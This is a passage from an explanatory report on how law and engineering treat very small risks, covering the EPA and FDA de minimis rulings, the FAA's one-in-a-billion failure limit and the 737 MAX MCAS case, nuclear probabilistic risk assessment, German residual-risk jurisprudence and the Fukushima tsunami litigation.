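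The EPA could have used its own estimate of between less than one and 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people who lived around uncontrolled plants. At the top of that range, the average resident's risk was about 4 in a million a year, or 3 in 10,000 over 70 years. A 95 per cent cut would lower the lifetime figure to about 1.5 in 100,000. The court left the EPA to decide whether a risk of that size was acceptable, but told it to do so first, on health grounds alone. The EPA could then consider cost and feasibility when it added the margin of safety. The two-step test in the EPA's 1989 benzene rule comes from this ruling.

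Bork doubted estimates of this kind. He wrote that a straight line drawn down from high doses will always show some risk at low ones "because of the rules of arithmetic rather than because of any knowledge". He took this as a reason to give the agency more discretion in deciding what level counts as safe and how far below it to set the limit.

The ruling applied only to that part of the Clean Air Act. Three days later, in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), the D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA's decision to set recommended levels of zero for five known or probable carcinogens in drinking water. These levels were goals rather than enforceable limits, so setting them at zero could not close down an industry. The EPA's administrator also thought risk levels chosen under the Clean Air Act had little bearing on other statutes. Travis (1988) disagreed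 and suggested that a de minimis level based on the size of the exposed population could be used more widely.

### When Congress leaves no room

When Congress extended the Delaney Clause to colour additives in 1960, it said that a colour "shall be deemed unsafe" if the government finds that it causes cancer in people or animals. In 1986 the FDA nevertheless approved two dyes that had caused cancer in laboratory animals, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for use in cosmetics for the skin, hair and nails. A panel of government scientists estimated a person's lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion from the orange dye and one in nine million from the red.

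The FDA admitted that a literal reading of the clause would forbid both dyes. It argued that the de minimis doctrine gave it inherent authority to approve them, and that a lifetime risk below one in a million should generally qualify. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued.

In *Public Citizen v. Young*, the D.C. Circuit agreed that the risks were trivial. Judge Stephen Williams compared them with one-in-a-million risks, such as eating one peanut with the permitted amount of aflatoxin, a natural carcinogen, every 250 days, or spending 17 hours a year in Denver, where cosmic radiation is stronger than in Washington. The red dye's risk was one-ninth as large. Williams wrote that the case would have been suitable for a de minimis exception if the statute had allowed one.

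He also explained how a strict ban could make consumers less safe. The Delaney Clause applies only to cancer, so the FDA may approve a dye that is slightly toxic in some other way. If a manufacturer has to replace a carcinogenic dye that has a lifetime risk of 1 in 20 million with a toxic one that has a risk of 1 in 10 million, its customers face twice the risk. This assumes that the two harms are equally bad, but Williams noted that Congress may have considered death from cancer worse than other deaths.

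But Williams held "with some reluctance" that the clause had no exception. For every other danger, Congress had told the FDA to weigh several factors, but a finding that a colour caused cancer led automatically to a ban. Scientists had asked the House committee to let officials permit minute amounts of a carcinogen, and the committee had refused. Williams could see why, since members were alarmed about cancer and saw little value in colours. One congresswoman said that women liked bright lipstick but would rather do without a shade that could not be made safely. Congress had also expected the FDA to ask for a change in the law if the science improved.

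The exemption would not have saved the FDA any work either, because the agency had to finish its animal tests and then carry out a risk assessment before it could call the risks trivial.

The U.S. Department of Justice went further in its brief to the Supreme Court, *Cosmetic, Toiletry and Fragrance Association v. Public Citizen* (1988). It argued that the figures rested on worst-case assumptions and that in all likelihood nobody would ever get cancer from the dyes. That is easy to believe of the orange dye. If all 240 million Americans of the time had faced its estimated risk of one in 19 billion, the expected number of cancers over their lifetimes would have been about 0.01. At the red dye's estimated risk of one in nine million, it would have been about 27, so the claim about that dye depends on the true risk being well below the estimate, or on few people using the dye. The department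 nevertheless asked the Supreme Court not to take the case, partly because the government was still working out its own position.

The EPA tried a similar argument for pesticides. The law let farmers leave some residue of a carcinogenic pesticide on raw food, and the same concentration could remain after processing. But processing can concentrate a residue, as when grapes are dried into raisins. If the concentration rose above the limit for the raw food, the law treated the residue as a food additive, and the Delaney Clause applied. A 1987 National Academy of Sciences study had pointed out that this could ban one pesticide and permit another that posed a greater cancer risk. In 1988 the EPA decided to allow concentrated residues whose cancer risk was de minimis, which generally meant an added lifetime risk of one in a million or less, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress.

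In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this policy for four pesticides. The clause's history was a particular problem for the EPA. Congressman James Delaney had proposed it partly because the FDA had allowed small quantities of Aramite, a carcinogenic pesticide, in food. He wanted to stop officials from making the kind of exception the EPA was now claiming. The court acknowledged that the EPA's system might be more enlightened, but held that only Congress could adopt it.

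The ruling also threatened pesticide use on raw crops, because the EPA generally did not let farmers use a pesticide on a crop if the Delaney Clause barred its residue in food made from that crop. By 1993, Congress and the Clinton administration were debating whether to replace the zero-risk standard with "negligible risk", according to ACUS's *Procedures for Regulation of Pesticides* (1993).

Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause in the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996. The EPA must now find a "reasonable certainty" that a residue will do no harm, whether the food is raw or processed. This relaxed the standard for processed food but generally tightened it for raw food, for which the EPA could previously accept a higher cancer risk in return for a pesticide's benefits.

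The Delaney Clause still applies to other additives and to colours. In January 2025 the FDA revoked its approval of Red No. 3 in food and in medicines that people swallow. Food manufacturers have until January 2027 to stop using it. The dye had caused cancer in male rats at high doses, through a hormonal effect that the FDA said does not occur in humans. The agency reported no evidence that people were at risk. It acted because advocacy groups had petitioned it to apply the clause, which required it to revoke approval once the dye was found to cause cancer in rats.

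Red No. 3 was also at issue in *Public Citizen v. Young*, where Public Citizen challenged the FDA's repeated extensions of the dye's temporary approval for some uses. The FDA banned the dye in cosmetics in 1990 but took another 35 years to remove it from food. Even an absolute rule depends on officials to enforce it, and here they seem to have tolerated the dye for decades without any legal exemption.

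### Implied exemptions after *Loper Bright*

From 1984 to 2024, under a doctrine named after the case *Chevron*, judges accepted any reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute by the agency that administered it. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended this practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Hickman and Wildermuth's *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright* explains that the Court also recognised that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable". In those cases, a judge checks that the agency has stayed within its authority and reasoned properly.

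No court appears to have ruled on whether the implied de minimis power survives this change. There are good reasons to think it does. *Alabama Power* came five years before *Chevron*, and the doctrine is judges' presumption about what Congress intended, so it never depended on deference to agencies. In a 1992 tax case involving the chewing-gum maker Wrigley, the Supreme Court described the de minimis maxim as part of the legal background against which Congress writes every statute.

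Agencies may still find the power harder to use. In 2005 the D.C. Circuit deferred to the labour agency's view that the statute left room for a de minimis exception, so that federal employers need not bargain with unions over trivial changes in working conditions. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would have to decide independently whether Congress had ruled out an exception. Courts may continue to let agencies decide how small a change must be to count as trivial, since that looks more like a practical judgement. Nothing changes for the Delaney Clause, because the FDA and the EPA lost those cases while *Chevron* was still in force.

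A 2026 EPA decision also raises the question of whether the risk itself must be trivial, or only the effect of regulating it. In February the agency repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which had been the basis for limits on vehicle emissions. Its main argument was that the Clean Air Act does not authorise it to regulate vehicles to address global climate change. It added that even eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from US vehicles would have no material effect on the global climate through 2100.

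This resembles Leventhal's test of whether regulation would bring only a trivial gain. But the FDA had argued that the total harm from its dyes was close to nothing, while the EPA claims that one country's vehicles contribute little to a harm that may be very large. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected the agency's similar argument that a state had no right to sue because limits on new vehicles would do too little. If agencies could exempt every source that contributes a few per cent, none would regulate a problem that has many small causes.

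## How do aircraft and reactor certifiers decide that a failure is improbable enough?

Aviation also has the problem of many small causes, because dozens of different failures could bring down an airliner. Even if each is very unlikely, the combined chance of a crash may not be small. Certifiers therefore limit the probability of each failure to a level that should keep the total low. In the United States, the main limits come from rule 25.1309, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies to most systems on large aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the accompanying advisory circular, explains how a manufacturer can show that its design complies.

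The manufacturer lists what each system does and works out what would happen if the system stopped working or did the wrong thing. The FAA calls each outcome a *failure condition*. Engineers sort these conditions by severity, and the more severe the condition, the less probable it must be.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Expected occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
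| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | One or more in each aircraft's life |
| Major | Much smaller safety margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | Several across a number of aircraft |
| Hazardous | A few deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 10 million | A few across all aircraft of the type |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | None across all aircraft of the type |

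The limits are approximate because data on component failures are imprecise, so a calculated probability of 3 in a billion can still pass as "extremely improbable", the FAA's term for the last row. But if experience suggests that a catastrophic failure can happen, the design fails the test even if the calculated probability is low enough.

### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked out the figure in the 1960s and 1970s, starting with the certification of Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of 1 in 10 million per hour for all catastrophic system failures combined.

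Checking a design against the combined limit would have meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which the regulators found impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ 10) ÷ 100 = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000

The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and has kept it since. The assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft is a convenient guess. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each at the limit, would have three times the combined risk that the British regulators intended. In practice, many conditions are probably well below the limit, which would lower the total.

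The definition of "extremely improbable" also fits a single possible failure better than all of them combined. If a manufacturer sells 5,000 aircraft of one type and each flies 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 300 million hours. A failure at the limit would be expected 0.3 times in those hours, so it will probably never happen. If the aircraft has 100 different possible failures at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes is 30. The FAA warns that its figures are not goals for the accident rate.

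### Multiplying small probabilities

Nobody can test a system for a billion hours before selling it, so engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of its parts. In one common method, the *fault tree*, the engineer starts with the catastrophe and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The engineer multiplies the probabilities of two failures if both must happen, and adds them if either would be enough. Adding is accurate when both probabilities are small.

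Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers, either of which can control it, and each has a 2 in 100,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is

0.00002 × 0.00002 = 0.0000000004

This is 0.4 in a billion, so the design passes. But suppose that 1 per cent of computer failures have a cause that disables both machines, such as a leak in the bay where they sit or an error in the software they share. The chance of losing both this way is 0.01 × 0.00002, or 200 in a billion, which is 200 times the limit. A third computer of the same kind in the same bay would make almost no difference, because the leak or the error would disable it too. To keep the total below one in a billion, no more than about 3 in 100,000 computer failures could have a shared cause, and no manufacturer has enough failures on record to check that.

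The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look for shared causes of failure. They examine each part of the aircraft for equipment that could damage other equipment nearby, consider outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and check for errors in design, manufacture or maintenance that could affect several components at once.

The rule also forbids any single failure from being catastrophic, however unlikely it is. The FAA (1988) was already telling designers to assume that any one component could fail on any flight "regardless of its probability". The manufacturer therefore has to design the aircraft so that the crew can still land after a part fails, even one that supposedly fails only once in 10 billion hours. Multiple failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so the loss of both computers in the leaky bay would count as a single failure.

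This is close to the opposite of a de minimis rule, but it guards against bad estimates. If the failure estimate for a single part is wrong by a factor of 1,000, nothing else prevents the crash, whereas a second, truly independent part would still be working.

The FAA makes an exception for single failures so implausible that any knowledgeable and experienced person would say they simply would not occur. Engineers may leave these out, but may not use probabilities to justify doing so. The agency thus accepts that some dangers are too remote to consider, and relies on judgement to identify them.

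### The Boeing 737 MAX

All these limits depend on engineers putting a failure in the right class. Boeing rated a dangerous malfunction on the 737 MAX as only "major". Two nearly new 737 MAX aircraft later crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose further up when the plane was at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. A high reading from just one of the two sensors that measured this angle could activate the software. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

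According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, Boeing concluded that if MCAS activated when it should not, pilots would recognise the problem from the moving trim wheel, the change in flight path or the force on the control column. They would then correct it, and if it continued they would follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing therefore classed the failure as "major", which limited its probability to 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

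Boeing tested these assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. But it did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have set off other warnings. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed about speed and altitude. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the pilots did not fully counter the last few movements. A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. They switched off the electric trim, saw the problem return when they switched it back on, then switched it off again and landed safely.

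The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction in a simulator and described the condition as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds. (AirlineRatings, reporting on the Indonesian investigation, gives the assumed time as three seconds.) The committee said Boeing withheld the simulator result from the FAA, its customers and pilots.

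The Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumptions about pilots were wrong and did not fit the "major" classification. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) records that their final report listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors. If Boeing had classified the malfunction as catastrophic, the ban on single failures would have ruled out that design. The design passed because Boeing assumed that the pilots would act as the second safeguard.

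That assumption greatly affects the expected number of crashes. Over 300 million flight hours, a failure at the "major" limit would happen 3,000 times. If 1 crew in 100 failed to deal with it, there would be 30 crashes. After the Lion Air accident, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem. The FAA sent pilots instructions and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

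*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review of how MCAS was approved by an international team of regulators called the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), reports that the documents submitted to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. Boeing first designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns, then extended it to low speeds and made it more aggressive without consistently updating the safety assessments. The pilots' operating manual also lacked information about MCAS, because someone had decided to remove it from the draft.

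### What the FAA changed in 2024

The FAA revised rule 25.1309 in August 2024, drawing mostly on work that began long before the crashes. The revision mainly concerns *latent failures*, which nobody notices when they happen. Suppose a backup system has a 1 in 10 chance of being broken without anyone knowing, and the main system has a 1 in 100 million chance of failing per hour. The chance of both being broken is 1 in a billion per hour, which meets the limit on average. But 1 in 10 aircraft is a single failure away from disaster. The earlier regulations did not prevent this, as the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) explains.

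Manufacturers must now eliminate dangerous latent failures where practical, and otherwise keep the time they go unnoticed as short as possible. If one latent failure and one further failure would together be catastrophic, the latent failure must have no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present, and the further failure no more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring per hour. At both limits the combined risk would be 10 in a billion per hour, ten times the maximum allowed, so at least one of the probabilities has to be lower. If the latent failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present, the chance of the further failure can be no more than one in a million per hour.

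The FAA had proposed applying the 1 in 1,000 limit to a wider range of latent failures, including those that would be dangerous only when combined with several others. After manufacturers and foreign regulators objected, it kept the wider version only as guidance. The revision also put the ban on catastrophic single failures into the text of rule 25.1309. The FAA expected the changes to cost American manufacturers little because they already had to meet similar European rules to sell their aircraft in Europe.

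The new circular deals more directly with the mistake that Boeing made. Manufacturers should check that pilots will recognise a warning and have a reasonable chance of responding in time, and should consider what happens if they don't. In a law passed after the crashes, Congress had ordered the FAA to emphasise pilot response times. But the FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability that a pilot will make a mistake. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the manufacturer may treat a correct response as certain. A manufacturer that is too optimistic about pilots can therefore still put a failure in the wrong class.

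### Adding up the ways a reactor can fail

Reactor regulators began by requiring that every plant withstand a list of accidents, known as its design basis, and that its safety systems still work after any single failure. These requirements did not include an estimate of how likely a worse accident was. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen directed for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, was the first full attempt to calculate that probability.

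The method is now called *probabilistic risk assessment*. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a loss of outside electricity, and estimate how often each occurs. For each event they draw an *event tree*, which branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. They use fault trees to calculate the probabilities at the branches.

Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, both emergency generators then fail 1 time in 1,000, and workers fail to restore power before the fuel overheats 1 time in 10. The yearly probability of core damage by this route is

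0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000005

or 1 in 200,000. The analysts do the same for every other route and add the results to get the *core damage frequency*. They can then estimate how often damage to the core would lead to a large release of radioactive material, and how many people the release would harm.

Shared causes are as much of a problem for reactors as for aircraft. If each of two generators fails to start 1 time in 100, multiplication gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail, but a single flood could disable both, along with the outside power supply. The tsunami at Fukushima in 2011 did much the same. Unlike the FAA, which considers it infeasible to estimate the probability of pilot error, reactor analysts do estimate the probability that operators will make mistakes. These estimates are rough, but they at least keep analysts from assuming that operators never make mistakes.

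The *Reactor Safety Study* estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. The study had treated small leaks and human error as more important than the large pipe breaks that regulators had worried about most, so the accident increased interest in its method.

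### A tenth of one per cent

In 1986 the Commission adopted safety goals that compare the risk from a reactor with the risks people already face. For an average person living within about a mile of the plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the total risk of dying in other accidents. For people within about 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes.

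At the time, about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer. The goals therefore allowed yearly risks of about 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million. Over 70 years, the allowed cancer risk adds up to 1.4 in 10,000, slightly more than the EPA usually presumes acceptable for the neighbours of a factory. Because the goals are tied to background risk, a reactor can become more dangerous and still meet them if more people die on the roads or from drug overdoses.

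Calculating deaths among a plant's neighbours requires assumptions about weather, evacuation and the effects of radiation, so the Commission's staff generally use two simpler benchmarks. Core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large release early in an accident, before people nearby can evacuate, less than once in 100,000 reactor-years. At the second benchmark, a plant meets the goal for prompt deaths if a large early release would kill no more than 5 per cent of its nearest neighbours, since 5 per cent of 1 in 100,000 is 5 in 10 million.

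These benchmarks guide decisions and are not legal limits on existing plants. The Commission's guidance for changes to a plant, first issued in 1998, has something closer to a de minimis threshold. If a change adds less than one in a million per year to the core damage frequency, the staff treat the increase as very small and will normally consider it without a full calculation of the plant's total risk. Fifty changes just below that level could add nearly 5 in 100,000 per year, half the benchmark, so the guidance tells operators to keep track of the cumulative effect.

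Core damage is a poor benchmark for some new designs, such as reactors whose fuel is already molten. In 2019 Congress told the Commission to write a licensing framework for any type of reactor, and gave it until the end of 2027. The Commission's staff wanted to include the 1986 health goals in the new rule, known as Part 53. In 2024 the commissioners told the staff to let each applicant propose its own measure of overall risk instead, and the Commission published a proposed rule that October. President Trump's order of May 2025 covered the Commission's other regulations as well as its radiation rules, so the new framework became part of a much larger rewrite during 2026.

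### The limits and the record

About 400 power reactors operate worldwide. If each had a core damage frequency of exactly 1 in 10,000 per year, there would be an average of 0.04 core damage events a year (400 ÷ 10,000), or one every 25 years.

The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate there should have been about two core damage events. There have been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, not counting several smaller meltdowns, mostly in early or experimental reactors. Fukushima counts as one accident, even though three reactors melted down, because the same tsunami caused all three meltdowns. If two accidents are expected, chance alone would produce three or more about 32 per cent of the time, so the record is consistent with the benchmark.

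Three accidents are much harder to reconcile with a lower figure. If the average reactor had a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, the chance of three or more accidents by now would be about 1 in 900. That doesn't refute a low estimate for a particular modern plant, since no Western regulator would have licensed Chernobyl's design, and operators everywhere made improvements after each accident. The United States has had one of the three accidents in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, compared with the half an accident that the benchmark would predict.

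Airlines have done better against their starting point. JATR put the worldwide average in the five years to 2019 at one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. IATA, the airlines' trade association, reported seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one per 5.8 million. If an average flight lasts two hours, that is one per 11.6 million hours, compared with the one per million hours that the British regulators started from.

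The limit for all system failures combined, 1 in 10 million per hour, would allow about eight catastrophes in those 81 million hours. Airlines would have been within the limit even if faulty systems had caused all seven of the fatal accidents in 2024. Many fatal accidents have causes that rule 25.1309 does not cover. One example is the collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people.

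The average can be good even when one aircraft type is very dangerous, though. The MCAS malfunction had destroyed two MAX aircraft by the time regulators grounded the type in March 2019, less than two years after the first delivery. Fewer than 400 had entered service. Even if 400 had flown 4,000 hours a year for two full years, a failure at the one-in-a-billion limit would have been expected only about 0.003 times.

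## What happens when an excluded catastrophe occurs?

A reactor's design basis is the list of events that it must by rule withstand. The list covers accidents inside the plant, such as a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe, and outside events such as earthquakes and floods, each of a stated size. Engineers have to show, using cautious assumptions, that the reactor would shut down, stay cool and contain its radioactive material. They don't have to show this for events outside the list, such as a stronger earthquake or a higher flood. If such an event occurs, the people nearby depend on whatever safety margin the engineers left and on the emergency plans.

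Designers of older nuclear plants usually took the worst event on record and added a safety margin. Regulators in western Europe now expect plants to withstand any natural event with a yearly chance of at least 1 in 10,000. A plant designed to that standard and run for 60 years has about a 0.6 per cent chance of facing a higher flood than its designers assumed, and about the same chance of facing a stronger earthquake.

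Exceeding the design basis does not always cause an accident. In 2007 an earthquake shook the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in Japan much harder than its designers had assumed, and the reactors still shut down safely. Plants have less margin against floods because of what engineers call a *cliff edge*: water just below the top of a wall does no damage, but slightly higher water may reach every generator on the site.

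### The risk that citizens must bear

West Germany's Constitutional Court gave the best-known legal defence of excluding some risks. The owner of a farm within a mile of a planned reactor at Kalkar had sued to revoke the reactor's licence. The reactor was a fast breeder, a type that produces plutonium as it runs. The Atomic Energy Act required builders to take every precaution necessary in the light of current science and technology. An appeal court doubted that this requirement was specific enough for such a dangerous machine.

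In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act. It read the Act as tolerating no actual damage from a reactor, but as allowing a licence even though nobody can rule out future damage with absolute certainty. Under this reading, an accident must be as unlikely as possible, and the more harm it could cause, the less likely it must be.

The court's test was whether damage appeared practically excluded given current science and technology. The judges reasoned that any uncertainty beyond this "threshold of practical reason" comes from the limits of human knowledge and is inescapable, so all citizens must bear it as a burden of living in society. German lawyers call the risk that remains *residual risk*.

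The judges set no numerical threshold because they thought a rigid rule would hold back safety as well as technology. They left the executive to adjust the precautions as science advanced. A danger dismissed under the standard of practical reason may therefore need precautions later, and the court told parliament to re-examine its decision if circumstances changed.

The argument works better for unknown dangers than for known ones. No one can plan for an accident that nobody has imagined. But engineers can imagine an airliner hitting a reactor and estimate how often it would happen. If they leave it out, they do so because of cost or low probability rather than ignorance. Marburger (1981), a German legal scholar, noted that even a remote possibility of harm can in exceptional cases count as a danger that the state must avert.

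Later courts made it harder to dismiss a danger as residual. In 1985 the Federal Administrative Court, ruling on a planned reactor at Wyhl, required precautions even against harms that science could neither confirm nor rule out. But it left the assessment of those risks to the authorities and told judges not to substitute their own.

By the early 1980s, German guidelines required new reactors to withstand the crash of a Phantom fighter jet, but the accidental crash of a large airliner remained a residual risk. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, people living near a spent-fuel store at Brunsbüttel argued that the authorities had to protect them from a deliberate crash. The Federal Administrative Court ruled in 2008 that the authorities could not simply treat terrorism as a residual risk, and that neighbours could sue over protection against it.

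A court in Schleswig revoked the store's licence in 2013 because officials had not properly examined a possible Airbus A380 crash or an attack with modern anti-tank weapons. The decision became final in 2015. The spent fuel stayed where it was because there was nowhere else to put it. In 2021 parliament amended the Act to leave the assessment of such attacks largely to the executive.

Parliament can also decide that citizens should no longer bear the residual risk. After the Fukushima accident, it sped up Germany's exit from nuclear power, and the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Die Dreizehnte Novelle des Atomgesetzes ist im Wesentlichen mit dem Grundgesetz vereinbar* (2016) upheld most of that law. The judges accepted that parliament could act without new evidence that German reactors were dangerous.

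### The wave at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) opened the six reactors of Fukushima Daiichi between 1971 and 1979. They were originally designed for a tsunami about 3.1 metres high, the height of a wave that had crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. The main buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood 10 metres above sea level. In 2002 TEPCO raised the design height to 5.7 metres, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The method started from the worst past tsunami known to have affected a site, so it could easily miss a danger with no precedent nearby.

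In July of that year, the government's earthquake research committee published a forecast without this limitation. In 1896 an earthquake off the Sanriku coast, north of Fukushima, had caused a devastating tsunami. The committee thought a similar earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, which also runs past Fukushima. It estimated the chance of such an earthquake within 30 years at about 20 per cent for the whole zone and about 6 per cent for any one stretch.

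A 6 per cent chance in 30 years is about 1 in 500 per year, or 20 times the European threshold of 1 in 10,000. The comparison is rough, because not every such earthquake would have flooded the plant. Still, anyone who believed the forecast could hardly have called the danger de minimis. People argued over whether to believe it, because no such earthquake had been recorded off Fukushima and seismologists disagreed.

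According to the Supreme Court of Japan's *2021(Ju)342* (2022), regulators told operators in 2006 to recheck their plants under a new guide, which covered even "extremely rare" tsunamis if it was appropriate to assume them. TEPCO asked an affiliated company to calculate what the 2002 forecast would mean for Fukushima. In 2008 the company calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.707 metres on the south-east side of the site, with water about 2.6 metres deep beside Unit 4.

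TEPCO began to study countermeasures, then decided to take no immediate action and to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to research the forecast instead. TEPCO gave the 15.7-metre figure to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 11 March cut off outside electricity. The sea then flooded almost the whole site to a depth of up to 5.5 metres, disabling the emergency power systems of Units 1 to 4. The cores of Units 1 to 3 overheated and melted. More than 22,600 people were still displaced in May 2026, according to *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet Caixin (财新网).

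### Was the tsunami foreseeable?

Residents sued the state for failing to make TEPCO act on the 2002 forecast, and the lower courts disagreed with one another. A Fukushima court held that both the state and TEPCO should have foreseen a wave of up to 15.7 metres (*Government, Tepco ordered to pay ¥500 million in damages for Fukushima disaster*, The Japan Times, 2017).

In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court rejected the claims against the state by three votes to one, without deciding whether the tsunami was foreseeable. It reasoned that if the minister had ordered TEPCO to act, the company would probably have built a seawall against the wave in its 2008 estimate, mainly on the south-east side. That wall would probably not have kept the sea out, because the real earthquake released more than 20 times as much energy as the one in the forecast and the water came in from the east as well.

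On this reasoning, the more a disaster exceeds a warning, the easier it is to escape liability for ignoring the warning. Justice Koichi Kusano tried to answer that objection by considering an earthquake only as large as the forecast. He concluded that the plant would probably have survived it without any new defences, so the state would not be liable on that assumption either. His conclusion relied partly on luck, because Unit 3 was drawing power through Unit 2 that day and Unit 4's fuel was out of the reactor. Kusano admitted that this reliance on chance horrified him.

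Justice Mamoru Miura dissented. He thought the law required the minister to use the latest science to prevent even extremely rare disasters, and he would have held the state liable.

The majority's argument depends on the assumption that TEPCO would have built a wall and done nothing else. Justice Hiroyuki Kanno defended that assumption, saying that no expert seems to have seriously argued for additional protection before the accident. But a month later, in a suit by TEPCO's shareholders, the Tokyo District Court found that watertight buildings could have prevented the disaster, according to ABC News' *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis* (2022). The court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, or $90 billion.

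The Tokyo High Court reversed that order in June 2025. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the judge found that the 2002 forecast did not give TEPCO enough reason to start construction quickly, and that the tsunami was "not foreseeable". But according to *東電株主代表訴訟・控訴審の株主敗訴* (2025), a protest statement by Japan's Green party (緑の党グリーンズジャパン), the court also thought that a nuclear accident could lead to the collapse of the country, and that operators therefore had a duty to act on the latest knowledge. If the possible harm is that great, weaker evidence should be enough to justify precautions, though it may not be enough to make individuals pay 13 trillion yen.

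Three months earlier, the Supreme Court had upheld the acquittals of two former executives charged with criminal negligence. The charges included the deaths of 44 elderly patients during or after evacuation. Newsday reported that the court did not consider the 2002 forecast reliable enough for TEPCO's managers to have predicted a tsunami of that size.

Courts have continued to reject claims against the state. *前回審査会（第69回）以降に判決のあった訴訟について* (2026), a list from Japan's education ministry (文部科学省), records that Supreme Court decisions in January 2026 made eight High Court damages rulings final. In October the Sendai High Court ruled that the state was not liable to residents of Tsushima, a district that remains almost entirely closed, according to しんぶん赤旗's *故郷きれいにして返せ* (2026). The residents plan to appeal. Later that month the Tokyo District Court ordered TEPCO to pay 212 people a total of about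 63 million yen, or about 300,000 yen each, but rejected the claims against the state.

TEPCO has to pay because Japanese law makes nuclear operators liable even when they are not at fault. Kanno argued that the public should also share the cost, since nuclear power was national policy and everyone used the electricity. He noted that the state had already given TEPCO about 10 trillion yen in financial help. The German court had expected all citizens to bear the residual risk, but sharing the cost spreads only part of that burden, because the people of Tsushima still can't go home.

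### Leaving an event out of the plans

No plant can withstand everything, so somebody has to decide how high to build the sea wall. A wall built for a 16-metre wave won't stop a 20-metre one. Kanno compared the state to a hospital after a fatal accident. A court can't find the hospital negligent for lacking a device that no other hospital had and no standard required.

This argument is a good defence of building a wall of finite height, but not of having no plan for water coming over the top. Japan's 1990 design guide told designers they need not consider a long loss of all mains and generator power, because workers could be expected to restore one or the other. When neither came back at Fukushima, workers took batteries from cars to power the instruments. Officials had prepared to evacuate people within 8 to 10 kilometres of a plant, but the government had to evacuate everyone within 20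 kilometres.

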